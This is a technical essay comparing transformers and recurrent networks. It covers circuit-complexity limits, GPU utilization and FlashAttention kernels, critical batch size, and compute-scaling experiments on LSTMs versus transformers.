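Merrill and Sabharwal drew a broader conjecture from the theorem about transformers, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. They speculate that any architecture as parallelizable as the transformer will have similar limits. Training at very large scale seems to require parallelism, so if the conjecture is true, every large language model might share these limits, whatever its design.

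The plausibility of the conjecture depends on what "as parallelizable" means. If it means finishing in a constant number of rounds, with simple units and a polynomial amount of hardware, the conjecture nearly restates the definition of TC0. S4 and Mamba fit it well, although their designers were trying to avoid attention. If it means only that the network trains efficiently on a GPU, the conjecture is much less certain. A network that needs log n rounds, such as the linear RNN with swap matrices, isn't limited to constant depth, and log n is only 12 for a text of 4,096 tokens. Whether such networks run fast enough in practice has to be measured.

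A weaker form of the tradeoff is more likely to hold. Some problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as solving a general system of linear inequalities or evaluating an arbitrary circuit, seem hard to speed up much with parallel hardware. Most theorists expect that no number of processors will reduce them to a few rounds, though this too is unproved. A one-pass RNN with a small state wouldn't solve these problems either, so they are no reason to prefer it.

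Merrill and Sabharwal also mention that the limits might help. A model that can express fewer functions has fewer wrong ones to choose from, so the restriction might be a useful inductive bias. They have no evidence for this, but if it were true, parallel designs would have a learning advantage unrelated to hardware speed.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

Language models can get around the limit on a single pass by writing down intermediate results, a method called chain of thought. A transformer can read the first swap, write the new arrangement, read that arrangement together with the second swap, write the next one, and so on. Each written arrangement requires only a small lookup. The text stores the current arrangement in place of a hidden state, and a thousand swaps take at least a thousand sequential steps.

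How much this adds depends on the number of written steps. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main results for inputs of length n, with precision of order log n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| On the order of log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| On the order of n | Only problems solvable in time n² |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
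| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

The rows for linear and polynomial numbers of steps assume an idealized form of attention that averages only the positions with the highest score. The other rows hold for ordinary softmax attention. A few written steps do not take a transformer beyond TC0, but a number of steps proportional to the length of the input is enough to solve the cups problem.

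Training speed depends on when the sequential work happens. If the training text already contains the intermediate steps, teacher forcing lets the transformer learn from all of them in parallel, whereas a nonlinear RNN must still go through them one by one. The transformer's advantage is smaller when the text lacks the steps and the model must generate them itself, as in reinforcement learning, because generation then becomes part of training.

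Like the universality theorems, these results don't guarantee that training will find the right weights, and a trained model may still make an error in a long chain.

### How firm the limits are

The TC0 theorem rules nothing out at any particular length. If each round of pairwise merging takes two layers, a 60-layer transformer could in principle combine 2³⁰ swaps, or about a billion. Merging two rearrangements is a lookup among 120 × 120 = 14,400 cases, which is within reach of a large feedforward network. A failure on a few hundred swaps would therefore point to training or to the size of the model. The negative results also concern exact answers on every input, and a language model can be useful even if its answers are sometimes approximate or wrong.

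The other weakness is that the argument about cups depends on TC0 and NC1 being different, which theorists are a long way from proving. In October 2025 the blog Computational Complexity (2025) noted that nobody could even show that NEXP, an enormous class of problems, contains a problem that TC0 circuits can't solve when each input length may have its own circuit. The blog compared those circuits to neural networks, whose weights developers retrain when they build larger networks.

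*TC0 wires*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, listed the separation of TC0 from NC1 as open on 10 August 2026. According to the entry, the best bound of its kind is that a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + c⁻ᵈ) wires, with c ≈ 2.41, to decide whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd. For a million bits, this is about 2.7 million wires at depth 3 but barely more than a million at depth 10. Proving a bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, for every c above 1, would show that TC0 and NC1 differ. A known barrier blocks the most natural methods of closing this seemingly small gap.

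There is no sign that anyone has separated TC0 from NC1 since August, although AI systems solved many famous problems in the autumn of 2026. When OpenAI published 372 results in October, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) pointed out that several of the central separations were missing, including P ≠ NP. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which separates two classes of circuits that add and multiply numbers. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes, which concern circuits that work on bits. The 48 newest reports listed by ECCC (2026), an online archive for complexity theory, run to 21 November and include a proof that NL = UL, but none announces a separation of TC0 from NC1.

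One limit on transformers does not depend on any unproved separation between complexity classes. Merrill and Sabharwal tightened their original theorem enough to show that no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent, a sum over all the ways of picking one entry from each row and column of a matrix. The result is little help in comparing transformers with RNNs, because nobody expects an RNN to compute permanents in one pass either.

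### More expressive rivals that lost

If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth can't track five cups through a text of any length, but the earlier nonlinear RNNs can do so in a single pass. This counts against the idea that transformers replaced RNNs because they can compute more. It fits the hardware explanation, since the recurrence that gives RNNs this ability also makes them slow to train.

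However, transformers can also compute some things that RNNs can't. Deciding whether the second half of a text repeats the first requires remembering the whole first half, so an RNN with a fixed number of bits in its state fails once the text is long enough. Attention can compare each token directly with its counterpart. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise proved that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d written out in its input, and they cite an earlier result that LSTMs cannot evaluate Boolean formulas. For ordinary text, looking things up may matter more than following a long series of swaps.

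The proofs therefore weaken the version of the expressivity explanation in which the transformer is simply the more powerful computer. They do not affect Gwern's point about direct access to the whole history, which is partly a claim about what a network with limited memory can compute.

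## Measurements of how well models use a GPU during training

Circuit depth is the number of steps that must run one after another. It doesn't measure how long each step takes, which on a GPU depends largely on whether the memory can supply numbers as fast as the chip can multiply them.

### Peak speed and memory bandwidth

Most of a modern GPU's speed comes from its matrix units, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. On the H100, the NVIDIA chip used in most of the experiments below, they do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The general-purpose units do 67 trillion on 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion for the matrix units, but that figure assumes that half the weights are zeros the chip can skip, so the peak for ordinary training is half that. The main memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

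A program therefore has to do about 295 operations for every byte it fetches (989 ÷ 3.35), or the matrix units will be idle part of the time. The roofline model puts this as a formula:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

On a graph, speed rises with arithmetic intensity until it reaches the peak, then stays flat, like a roof. ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026), a set of slides from a supercomputing course, calls the intensity at the corner the "machine balance". Only bytes that travel to or from main memory count, so a program can raise its intensity by keeping data in the small, fast memories on the chip.

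The break-even point differs between chips and number formats. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, now in full production, does 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 19.2 trillion bytes per second of bandwidth, according to its specifications. Its break-even point is therefore about 208 operations per byte. In 8-bit arithmetic, it does 17,500 trillion operations per second, which raises the break-even point to 911.

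### One LSTM layer on an H100

An LSTM layer has four recurrent matrices, which multiply the previous hidden state at every step. At a width of 4,096, they contain 4 × 4,096² weights, or about 67 million, and take up 134 MB in 16-bit numbers. Each step multiplies and adds once per weight, for a total of 134 million operations. If the chip rereads the weights at every step, it does about one operation per byte read.

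Reading 134 MB takes the H100 about 40 microseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.14 microseconds. The forward pass through this one layer would take 0.16 seconds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, and the matrix units would be busy for a third of one percent of that time. The LSTM also has weights that multiply the incoming tokens, but a program can apply those to the whole sequence in advance. Pöppel, Beck and Hochreiter (2024) found in *FlashRNN* that this multiplication adds little to the running time.

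A transformer applies each weight matrix to all the tokens at once. For a 4,096-wide matrix and 4,096 tokens, this gives about 1,365 operations per byte, well above break-even.

| Computation | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of H100 peak |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM step, 1 sequence | 1 | 0.3% |
| LSTM step, 16 sequences | 16 | 5% |
| LSTM step, 128 sequences | 128 | 43% |
| 4,096-wide matrix, 1 token | 1 | 0.3% |
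| 4,096-wide matrix, 4,096 tokens | 1,365 | 100% |

The LSTM rows count only the weights because the hidden states are much smaller at these batch sizes. The fourth row is for a transformer generating text for a single user, when it uses the chip as badly as the LSTM does.

### Running many sequences at once

RNNs can make better use of a GPU by advancing many sequences by one step together, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them. With about 295 sequences per GPU, the LSTM layer in the table reaches the break-even point without any parallelism along the sequence.

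Memory is the first obstacle, because the program has to store values from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. For each token, this LSTM layer has four gate vectors and two state vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, which take up 49 KB in 16-bit form. For 295 sequences of 4,096 tokens, a single layer needs 59 GB of the H100's 80 GB. A program can discard some of these values and recompute them later, but this requires extra arithmetic.

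Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) write in *M²RNN* that even 16 sequences per GPU are "rarely feasible" for large models. They add that the matrix instruction FlashRNN uses works on 16 rows at a time, so with a batch of four sequences the program fills the other 12 rows with zeros and wastes 75 percent of the recurrent arithmetic.

The second obstacle is that a model learns less from the same text when the batch is too large. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of how to adjust the weights, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, the extra accuracy hardly helps and doesn't make up for the smaller number of updates.

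Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size for OLMo, a family of openly published transformers, at 1 and 7 billion parameters. They took copies of a model saved at various stages of training and trained each for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes. For both models, it was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 17 million tokens (4,096 sequences of 4,096 tokens). As a check, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch size that grew with the critical size. It reached a slightly better loss than the original run with 43 percent fewer updates.

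A batch of 4,096 sequences can supply about 14 GPUs with the 295 sequences each needs for the LSTM layer. A transformer needs only 295 tokens per GPU, so the same batch could in principle supply about 57,000 GPUs. With 10,000 GPUs, each holding its own copy of the LSTM layer, the batch would need 2.95 million sequences, or 12 billion tokens. That is 720 times the critical size, and a training set of 15 trillion tokens would allow only about 1,240 updates.

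The critical batch size does grow with the amount of training data. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that data matters much more than model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives their fitted law as

critical batch in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

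For 15 trillion tokens this comes to about 36 million, though that is a long extrapolation from small models. The LSTM's batch would still be more than 300 times too large. All these measurements come from transformers or similar models, and an LSTM's critical batch size may be different, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger for simple batching to work on 10,000 GPUs.

Splitting the network by layers is a better reply. Suppose each of 100 GPUs holds one layer of a 100-layer LSTM. The second layer can process the first token while the first layer processes the second token, and so on up the stack, so all 100 GPUs work on the same 295 sequences. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 100 copies of the network and 29,500 sequences, only about seven times the critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured. A cluster of about 1,400 GPUs would not exceed that size.

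This calculation is idealized, since each GPU would have to send its results to the next within about 40 microseconds at each of 4,096 steps, with most of its memory already full. Shorter training sequences would ease the problem, but the training data would then contain no long-range connections. The calculation still suggests that sequential training may be possible at moderate scale, and that its disadvantage grows as companies use more chips. Transformers reach similar limits at larger scales. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024) lists critical batch size, data movement, latency and model depth among the constraints on distributed training in general.

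### Keeping the weights on the chip

The LSTM example assumed that the chip rereads the weights at every step. The weights don't change during a sequence, so a program can instead load them into on-chip memory once and leave them there. Programs that run on a GPU are called kernels, and one that does this is called a persistent kernel.

An H100 has 132 cores, each with 256 KB of fast shared memory and 256 KB of even faster registers. Together that is about 69 MB, so the 134 MB of the example layer do not fit. FlashRNN solves this by dividing the hidden state into separate "heads", as transformers do with attention. Each head has its own small recurrent matrices and does not use the other heads' states within the layer. Using four heads reduces the 134 MB to 34 MB, which fits. This restricts the recurrence, although later layers can combine the heads' outputs.

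Pöppel and colleagues cite a bandwidth of around 33 trillion bytes per second for the H100's shared memory, ten times that of its main memory. Break-even for weights in shared memory therefore falls to about 30 sequences. The steps must still run in order, and cores that share a head must exchange results before the next step can begin.

FlashRNN's kernels ran up to 50 times faster than a plain implementation in PyTorch, the standard programming library for neural networks, but the plain version was a weak baseline. With a single head of width 768 and 16 sequences, NVIDIA's LSTM code, which PyTorch can also call, was about three times faster than FlashRNN's best kernel. So RNNs already had quite efficient code before FlashRNN, at least at small widths.

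Long sequences remain difficult. Mishra and colleagues ran FlashRNN's kernels in 7-billion-parameter models. The throughput of one kernel, which does not keep the weights on the chip between steps, fell from 7.25 to 0.79 as the sequences grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A faster kernel that does keep them there ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens. Their own kernel for the GRU slowed less, from 12.81 to 7.63. Throughput probably fell because fewer long sequences fit in memory at once, which leaves less work to do in parallel at each step. Newton's method can compute a nonlinear recurrence in parallel along the sequence, but it needs extra memory and repeated passes.

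### Attention also needed special code

Attention in its simplest form has an intensity well below break-even, even though its computation is parallel. For n tokens, the program multiplies queries by keys to get an n × n table of scores and writes it to main memory. It then reads the table back to apply the softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those to average the values. With 16-bit numbers, these four transfers move 8n² bytes. With keys of length 128, the two matrix multiplications take 512n² operations, so the intensity is only 64 operations per byte, however long the sequence is. On an H100, that allows at most 22 percent of peak speed. At 32,768 tokens, the table for a single attention head takes up 2.1 GB.

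FlashAttention, a family of kernels that Tri Dao and colleagues began in 2022, avoids writing the table. It divides the keys and values into blocks, or tiles, and loads them one at a time into on-chip memory, where it computes the scores for a block of queries and adds their contribution to the output. The softmax divides by a sum over all the scores, which is not available until the kernel has processed the last block. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for faster GPU code, describes how a running softmax solves this problem by keeping the largest score, the sum and the output so far.

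Suppose the first block contains one key with score 1 and value 10, and the second contains one key with score 3 and value 20. After the first block, the largest score is 1, the sum is 1 and the output is 10. The second block raises the largest score to 3, so the kernel multiplies the old sum and output by e^(1−3), or 0.135, before adding the new terms. The sum becomes 1.135 and the output 21.35. Dividing the output by the sum gives 18.8, the same answer as an ordinary softmax over both keys. The result is exact apart from rounding, and the large table never leaves the chip.

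Each new generation of chips has required further work. FlashAttention-2 reached only about 35 percent of the H100's peak, while plain matrix multiplication reached 80 to 85 percent. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) redesigned the kernel for the B200, a newer NVIDIA chip. The B200's matrix units do 8,192 operations per clock cycle in each core, twice as many as the H100's, but the unit that computes exponentials still does only 16. For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, the matrix multiplications and the softmax's exponentials each take 1,024 cycles, so a kernel that did one after the other would leave the matrix units idle half the time.

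FlashAttention-4 therefore works on two tiles at once, computing exponentials for one while the matrix units process the other. It also calculates some exponentials with a polynomial on the general-purpose units and skips the rescaling step when the largest score has barely changed. Zadouri and colleagues measured up to 1,613 trillion operations per second, or 71 percent of peak. FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as NVIDIA's library, cuDNN 9.13, and up to 2.7 times as fast as an implementation in the programming language Triton. Later versions of cuDNN adopted many of the same techniques and perform about as well, according to the project's blog post, *FlashAttention-4*.

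In *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) gained another 7.3 percent on average over 24 test cases of up to 32,768 tokens. They subtract a fixed number from the scores instead of the running maximum, which removes most of the rescaling. With the mask that language models use, the backward pass became 8 percent faster, but the forward pass became 1.5 percent slower.

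Attention thus runs efficiently on today's GPUs partly because programmers have spent years writing specialized code for it. This complicates the hardware explanation, because some of the measured gap between transformers and RNNs may reflect how much effort programmers have put into each. But attention is also better suited to this kind of optimization. Its blocks of queries don't depend on one another, so programmers can rearrange the work freely, which they can't do with an LSTM because each step depends on the one before.

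### Utilization in whole training runs

A fast attention kernel does not guarantee a fast training run, because a run also includes other layers, communication between chips and weight updates. A common estimate of utilization for the whole run is

utilization ≈ 6 × weights × tokens ÷ (training time × number of chips × peak speed)

The 6 stands for a multiplication and an addition per weight in the forward pass and twice that in the backward pass. The estimate leaves out the computation of attention scores and counts the table of token vectors as if it required multiplication, so it is imprecise for small models. On the other hand, it does not count multiplying padding zeros as useful work.

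Pöppel and colleagues trained language models of roughly 165 million parameters on 15 billion tokens with eight H100s. Their LSTM models used a standard transformer design with LSTM layers in place of the attention layers. The transformer itself took 2.9 hours to train. The formula gives 1.46 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the eight chips could have done 8.3 × 10¹⁹ in that time, so utilization was about 18 percent. The table applies the same method to their LSTMs and to the 7-billion-parameter models of Mishra and colleagues, which use 1.1 billion of their parameters for each token. The last row is Meta's own figure for its largest Llama 3.1 model.

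| Training run or benchmark | Chips | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 162M (Pöppel and colleagues) | 8 H100s | 18% |
| LSTM, 190M, NVIDIA code (Pöppel and colleagues) | 8 H100s | 13% |
| LSTM, 164M, FlashRNN with 12 heads (Pöppel and colleagues) | 8 H100s | 9% |
| LSTM, 190M, FlashRNN with 1 head (Pöppel and colleagues) | 8 H100s | 6% |
| Transformer, 7B (Mishra and colleagues) | 8 H100s | 27% |
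| GRU, 7B (Mishra and colleagues) | 8 H100s | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |

The figures for the 7-billion-parameter models depend on the assumption that throughput is in billions of tokens per day, the unit in Mishra and colleagues' chart of training speed. The ratio between the transformer and GRU figures, about 2.2, is approximate because they come from separate benchmarks, which both used 4,096-token sequences but may have differed in other settings.

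In the small models, the gap is far narrower than the factor of 295 in the roofline example. The LSTM with NVIDIA's code achieved about three quarters of the transformer's utilization, and the slowest LSTM in the table achieved about a third. Pöppel and colleagues put the slowdown for 12 heads at roughly 25 percent, but their training times, 5.9 hours against 2.9, make it a factor of two. The main reason for the narrow gap is probably size. At a width of 768, the recurrent weights of an LSTM layer take up less than 5 MB and fit on the chip, and eight GPUs need far fewer sequences than 10,000 GPUs do. This width also puts the transformer at a disadvantage, because multiplying tokens by a 768-wide matrix cannot exceed 384 operations per byte, however many tokens there are.

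The hardware penalty for recurrence is thus modest in small experiments but, according to the roofline calculation, severe for wide layers on large clusters. The severe penalty is less certain because it was calculated, not measured on an actual LSTM of that size. Mishra and colleagues measured higher training throughput for Mamba-2, a linear RNN, than for the transformer on the same hardware at every sequence length they tried.

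Utilization also doesn't measure how much a model learns from each operation. Pöppel and colleagues trained all their models on the same 15 billion tokens, and the transformer reached a perplexity of 17.9, while the LSTMs scored between 21.9 and 25.8. Faster hardware would have shortened the LSTMs' training without changing those scores, although a faster LSTM could have trained on more text in the same time.

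The highest of those LSTM scores, 25.8, came from the fastest code. FlashRNN's version of the LSTM, with the same starting weights, took more than twice as long and reached 22.1. Pöppel and colleagues could not explain the difference in scores, since the two programs' results matched to within normal rounding error on any single call.

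## Experiments comparing transformers and LSTMs at equal computation

An LSTM that does 10¹⁸ operations at 5 percent of a chip's peak speed ends up with the same weights, apart from rounding, as one that does the same operations at 50 percent. Comparing a transformer and an LSTM after equal numbers of operations therefore removes the effect of how fast each runs on the chip. If the transformer still predicts text better, something other than speed must explain the difference.

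Pöppel and colleagues compared small transformer and LSTM models that did similar amounts of arithmetic, and the transformer performed better. Because the models were all one size, the results don't show whether the transformer's lead grows or shrinks with more computation.

### The LSTM curves of 2020

The curves that Gwern discussed come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Kaplan and colleagues mainly trained transformers, but for comparison they trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same web text, with the same context of 1,024 tokens. The large transformers had lower loss than LSTMs with the same number of parameters.

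The transformers' lead came from tokens later in the text. The LSTMs predicted the earliest tokens as well as the transformers did, but their loss stopped improving after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers' loss kept falling through the whole context. About nine tenths of the positions in a 1,024-token text come after the first 100.

These curves compare models by parameters rather than computation. This makes little difference for LSTMs and transformers, because both use each weight about once per token. The transformer also compares positions with one another, but at a width of 768 and a context of 1,024 tokens this adds only about 11 percent to the computation. The choice matters more for other designs, such as transformers that reuse the same weights several times per token. Kaplan and colleagues found that these did slightly better than standard transformers per parameter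 but slightly worse per operation.

### A fixed handicap or a ceiling

Researchers usually fit such curves with a power law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of training operations, A is a coefficient, and α is the scaling exponent. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. Doubling the computation multiplies the loss above E by 2^(−α), so a larger α means the loss falls faster as computation grows.

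There are two incompatible readings of Kaplan's results. In the 2020 comment, Gwern took them to mean that RNNs scale with the same exponent as transformers but a worse constant, so an LSTM might need, say, five times the operations at every scale. Faster or cheaper chips could make up for that. On the other reading, LSTMs stop benefiting from extra computation somewhere around 100 million parameters. A laboratory that had trained an LSTM the size of GPT-3 would then have gained very little, and faster chips could not have made LSTMs competitive.

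The 2020 curves can't show whether the loss would have kept falling slowly or levelled off, because the two look much alike over a limited range. It is also hard to predict what would have happened without transformers, because researchers might not have stuck with plain LSTMs. By 2017, translation systems such as GNMT already combined LSTMs with attention.

### A direct measurement of the gap

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how loss changes with computation for transformers and LSTMs. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million on C4, a public collection of web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and used software to count operations during training. For each design, they took the lowest loss any model reached at each amount of computation.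 They then subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest.

| Model | Coefficient A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Transformer in the style of 2017 | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM with one layer | 39.7 | 0.067 |

Gundlach and colleagues express the gap between LSTMs and transformers as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the number of operations an LSTM needs to reach a given loss divided by the number a transformer needs. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. They extrapolate to the amounts of computation used in 2017 and estimate a gain of about 77. They also cite two earlier estimates for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, one of 60 and one of 20 to 50.

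Later refinements to the transformer do not explain most of the gap. The 2017-style transformer lacks four of them, including better position encodings and normalization. Adding all four made it only 1.33 times as efficient at a loss of 5.3 and barely changed the exponent.

### What a thousandfold increase does to the gap

If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, it grows. Give the LSTM a thousand times more computation, and its loss above the irreducible level falls by a factor of 1000^0.067, or 1.59. The transformer achieves the same improvement with only 1.59^(1/0.093), or about 145, times more computation. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 1,000/145:

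growth of the gap = 1000^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 6.9

A tenfold disadvantage becomes a 69-fold one. If the transformer's budget increases a thousandfold, the LSTM needs about 14,600 times as much computation as before to keep up, so the gap grows even more, by a factor of 14.6.

On these numbers, the LSTM keeps improving without reaching a ceiling but falls further behind the transformer, so neither reading of the 2020 curves is right. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a very bad implementation would have been an obvious improvement, because it might have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one.

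### Weaknesses of the experiment

The extrapolation extends far beyond the data. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations. The fit uses only results from 10¹⁶ operations upwards, so the LSTM data behind it span about a factor of ten in computation. By the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach a loss of 4.4, so even the gain of 29 seems to involve some extrapolation.

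Small changes in the exponents also have large effects. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent up or down, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. Their estimate of all algorithmic progress up to 2023, most of which comes from the switch to transformers, then ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, with a central value of 3,360-fold. The main figures have changed a little since Forethought reported them as 6, 28 and 91, and are 7.9, 29 and 77 in the current version of the paper.

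The most serious weakness is the LSTM baseline, which had one layer at every size, while the transformers gained a layer for every 16 units of width, reaching 16 layers at a width of 256. In the largest LSTM, the table of token vectors accounts for about 94 percent of the parameters, and the recurrent layer has only 1.2 million. Gundlach and colleagues also tried two layers, which gave worse results at every scale and a lower exponent. But the second layer adds only about 6 percent to the largest model's parameters, so the extra computation can't explain the worse results. Either deep LSTMs are harder to train or the training recipe didn't suit them.

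Keeping the LSTM at one layer could itself lower the measured exponent. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) describes loss as a sum of separate terms for training time, width and depth, with the depth term inversely proportional to the number of layers. Its evidence comes from transformers, but if LSTMs behave similarly, a one-layer LSTM has a fixed amount of added loss that more width and data do not reduce. A power-law fit that doesn't account for this fixed loss would give a lower exponent.

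Based on the fitted curves, the penalty would have to be about 0.9 to make an LSTM with the transformer's exponent appear to have an exponent of 0.067 between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ operations. But at 10¹⁷ operations, the LSTM's loss is only about 0.6 higher than the transformer's. Without the penalty, its loss would therefore be well below the transformer's, which is hard to believe. A lack of depth may explain part of the difference in exponents, but probably not all of it.

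The sequences were also short (128 tokens), and the training program passed error signals back through only 32 steps of the LSTM. Short sequences should favor the LSTM, since Kaplan's LSTMs matched transformers early in the text, but the 32-step limit works against it because the LSTM gets no direct training signal about longer connections.

### A rough check with deeper LSTMs

The LSTMs of Pöppel and colleagues have a transformer's layered structure, so they avoid the single-layer problem. The best of them reached a perplexity of 21.9 and the transformer reached 17.9, which correspond to losses of 3.09 and 2.88. If the irreducible loss is again 1.9 and the transformer's exponent is between 0.093 and 0.154 (the higher value is one that Gundlach and colleagues quote from another study), the transformer could have matched the LSTM with between a third and a seventh of the computation. For an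 LSTM trained with the same number of operations, the one-layer curves predict a gap of about 55 times.

This estimate is crude because the two experiments used different text, and the irreducible loss may differ. Still, it suggests that a better-built LSTM would lose by much less than the one-layer baseline did. It also allows a direct test of the claim that parallelism is the main difference between the designs. The transformer's utilization in those runs was 1.4 to 3 times that of the LSTMs, which is less than the estimated gap in operations. So for models of about 165 million parameters on eight GPUs, higher GPU utilization was probably not the transformer's main advantage. The utilization gap might be far larger on thousands of GPUs.

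### Studies of scaling in other settings

In earlier work, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained word-level language models on growing amounts of text. LSTMs had almost exactly the same scaling exponent as recurrent highway networks, which apply several nonlinear layers within each step. This suggested that architecture barely affects scaling exponents, but both designs are recurrent, so the result doesn't show how a transformer would compare. LSTMs with four layers were about 1.5 percent less accurate than those with two, another sign that LSTMs did not easily benefit from added depth.

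*Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) compared translation models of about 300 million parameters, trained on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One was a transformer throughout, while another used a transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. Loss fell with more data at the same exponent for both. When exponents match, a worse architecture can reach any target loss by training on a fixed multiple of the data the better one needs. However, half of the mixed model was a transformer, and attention gave its LSTM access to the whole source sentence. Bansal and colleagues cautioned that the finding might not hold for very different architectures.

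In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured how loss falls with more computation for LSTMs and transformers trained to predict the next moments of recorded speech. The LSTMs could have several layers, with residual connections that carry each layer's input past it. Droppo and Elibol chose the best ratio of width to depth for each design. The LSTMs were better at small sizes, but the transformers improved faster with more computation.

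| Study | Networks compared | Loss measured against | Exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | One-layer LSTM, transformer | Computation | 0.067, 0.093 |
| Droppo and Elibol | LSTM with tuned depth, transformer | Computation | 0.167, 0.197 |
| Hestness and colleagues | LSTM, recurrent highway network | Data | 0.066 for both |
| Bansal and colleagues | Transformer with LSTM decoder, transformer | Data | About 0.25 for both |

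The exponents are comparable only within a study, because they depend on the data and the type of loss. With the speech exponents, a thousandfold increase in the LSTM's computation widens the gap by a factor of 2.9, less than half the growth in the text experiment. The speech result is important because it doesn't depend on one-layer LSTMs. It also partly supports using one layer in the text experiment. Droppo and Elibol found that LSTMs did best with one layer per 256 units of width, which means one or two layers at the widths that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Under the same rule, larger LSTMs need more layers, so the rule doesn't justify extrapolating the one-layer curve.

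Liu and Gore take the opposite view, that architectural details change only the coefficients. They derive an exponent of 1/3 for training time from the softmax, and an exponent of 1/6 for computation when a developer balances size and data optimally. LSTM language models also end in a softmax, so the same argument might apply to them. But Liu and Gore tested their formula only on families of transformers, and they describe it as a hypothesis that needs more testing. The hypothesis concerns large, well-trained models, and the exponent of 0.093 is far from 1/6, so the small models in the text experiment may not yet follow it. If it holds for LSTMs too, the gap should stop growing at some larger scale.

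### Why an LSTM might learn less from each operation

One explanation concerns the path of the training signal. To learn that a word affects a prediction many tokens later, a network needs a signal, the gradient, that travels back from the error to that word. In an RNN the gradient passes through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by another factor:

∂hₜ/∂hₛ = (∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁) × (∂hₜ₋₁/∂hₜ₋₂) × … × (∂hₛ₊₁/∂hₛ)

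A long product of factors below 1 shrinks towards zero, and a long product of factors above 1 explodes. The LSTM reduces this problem with a second state vector, the cell:

cₜ = fₜ·cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·gₜ

Here gₜ is new content, iₜ controls how much of it the network writes, and the forget gate fₜ controls how much of the old cell the network keeps. The forget gate has a value between 0 and 1 for each entry. Along the cell's direct path, each step multiplies the gradient by the forget gate, so a gate of 0.99 preserves 37 percent of the gradient over 100 steps.

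To carry a signal over many steps, an LSTM has to learn to keep its forget gate almost fully open. In the LSTMs of Gundlach and colleagues, the forget gate had a starting bias of 1, which gives a value of about 0.73 when the weights are small. At that value, about 0.004 percent of the signal remains after 32 steps. A transformer layer connects any two positions in one step, and even if its attention is spread evenly over 1,024 tokens, each token gets about 0.1 percent of the attention. This comparison ignores the other matrices on both paths, but it shows why an LSTM may have trouble discovering a distant connection.

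Direct access to earlier text would help a transformer even if gradients passed through an LSTM without degrading. An LSTM has to select what to store before it processes the text that makes the information useful. When a name from the first page comes up again on the third, an LSTM can use the earlier mention only if its state has retained it, whereas a transformer can look back at the first page.

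Memory size also matters. For each token, a transformer with 12 layers of width 768 stores a key and a value in every layer, or 18,432 numbers. An LSTM of the same depth and width has two state vectors per layer, which is also 18,432 numbers, but that is its memory for the entire text. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer stores 1,024 times as much as the LSTM. Widening the LSTM's state takes much more computation on any chip, because doubling the width quadruples the number of recurrent weights.

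Kaplan's curves by token position fit all three explanations, so they can't show which one matters most. Recall tests and experiments that vary the state size separate them better. In translation, a model whose LSTM decoder had attention to the source sentence scaled as well as a transformer, which hints that access is important.

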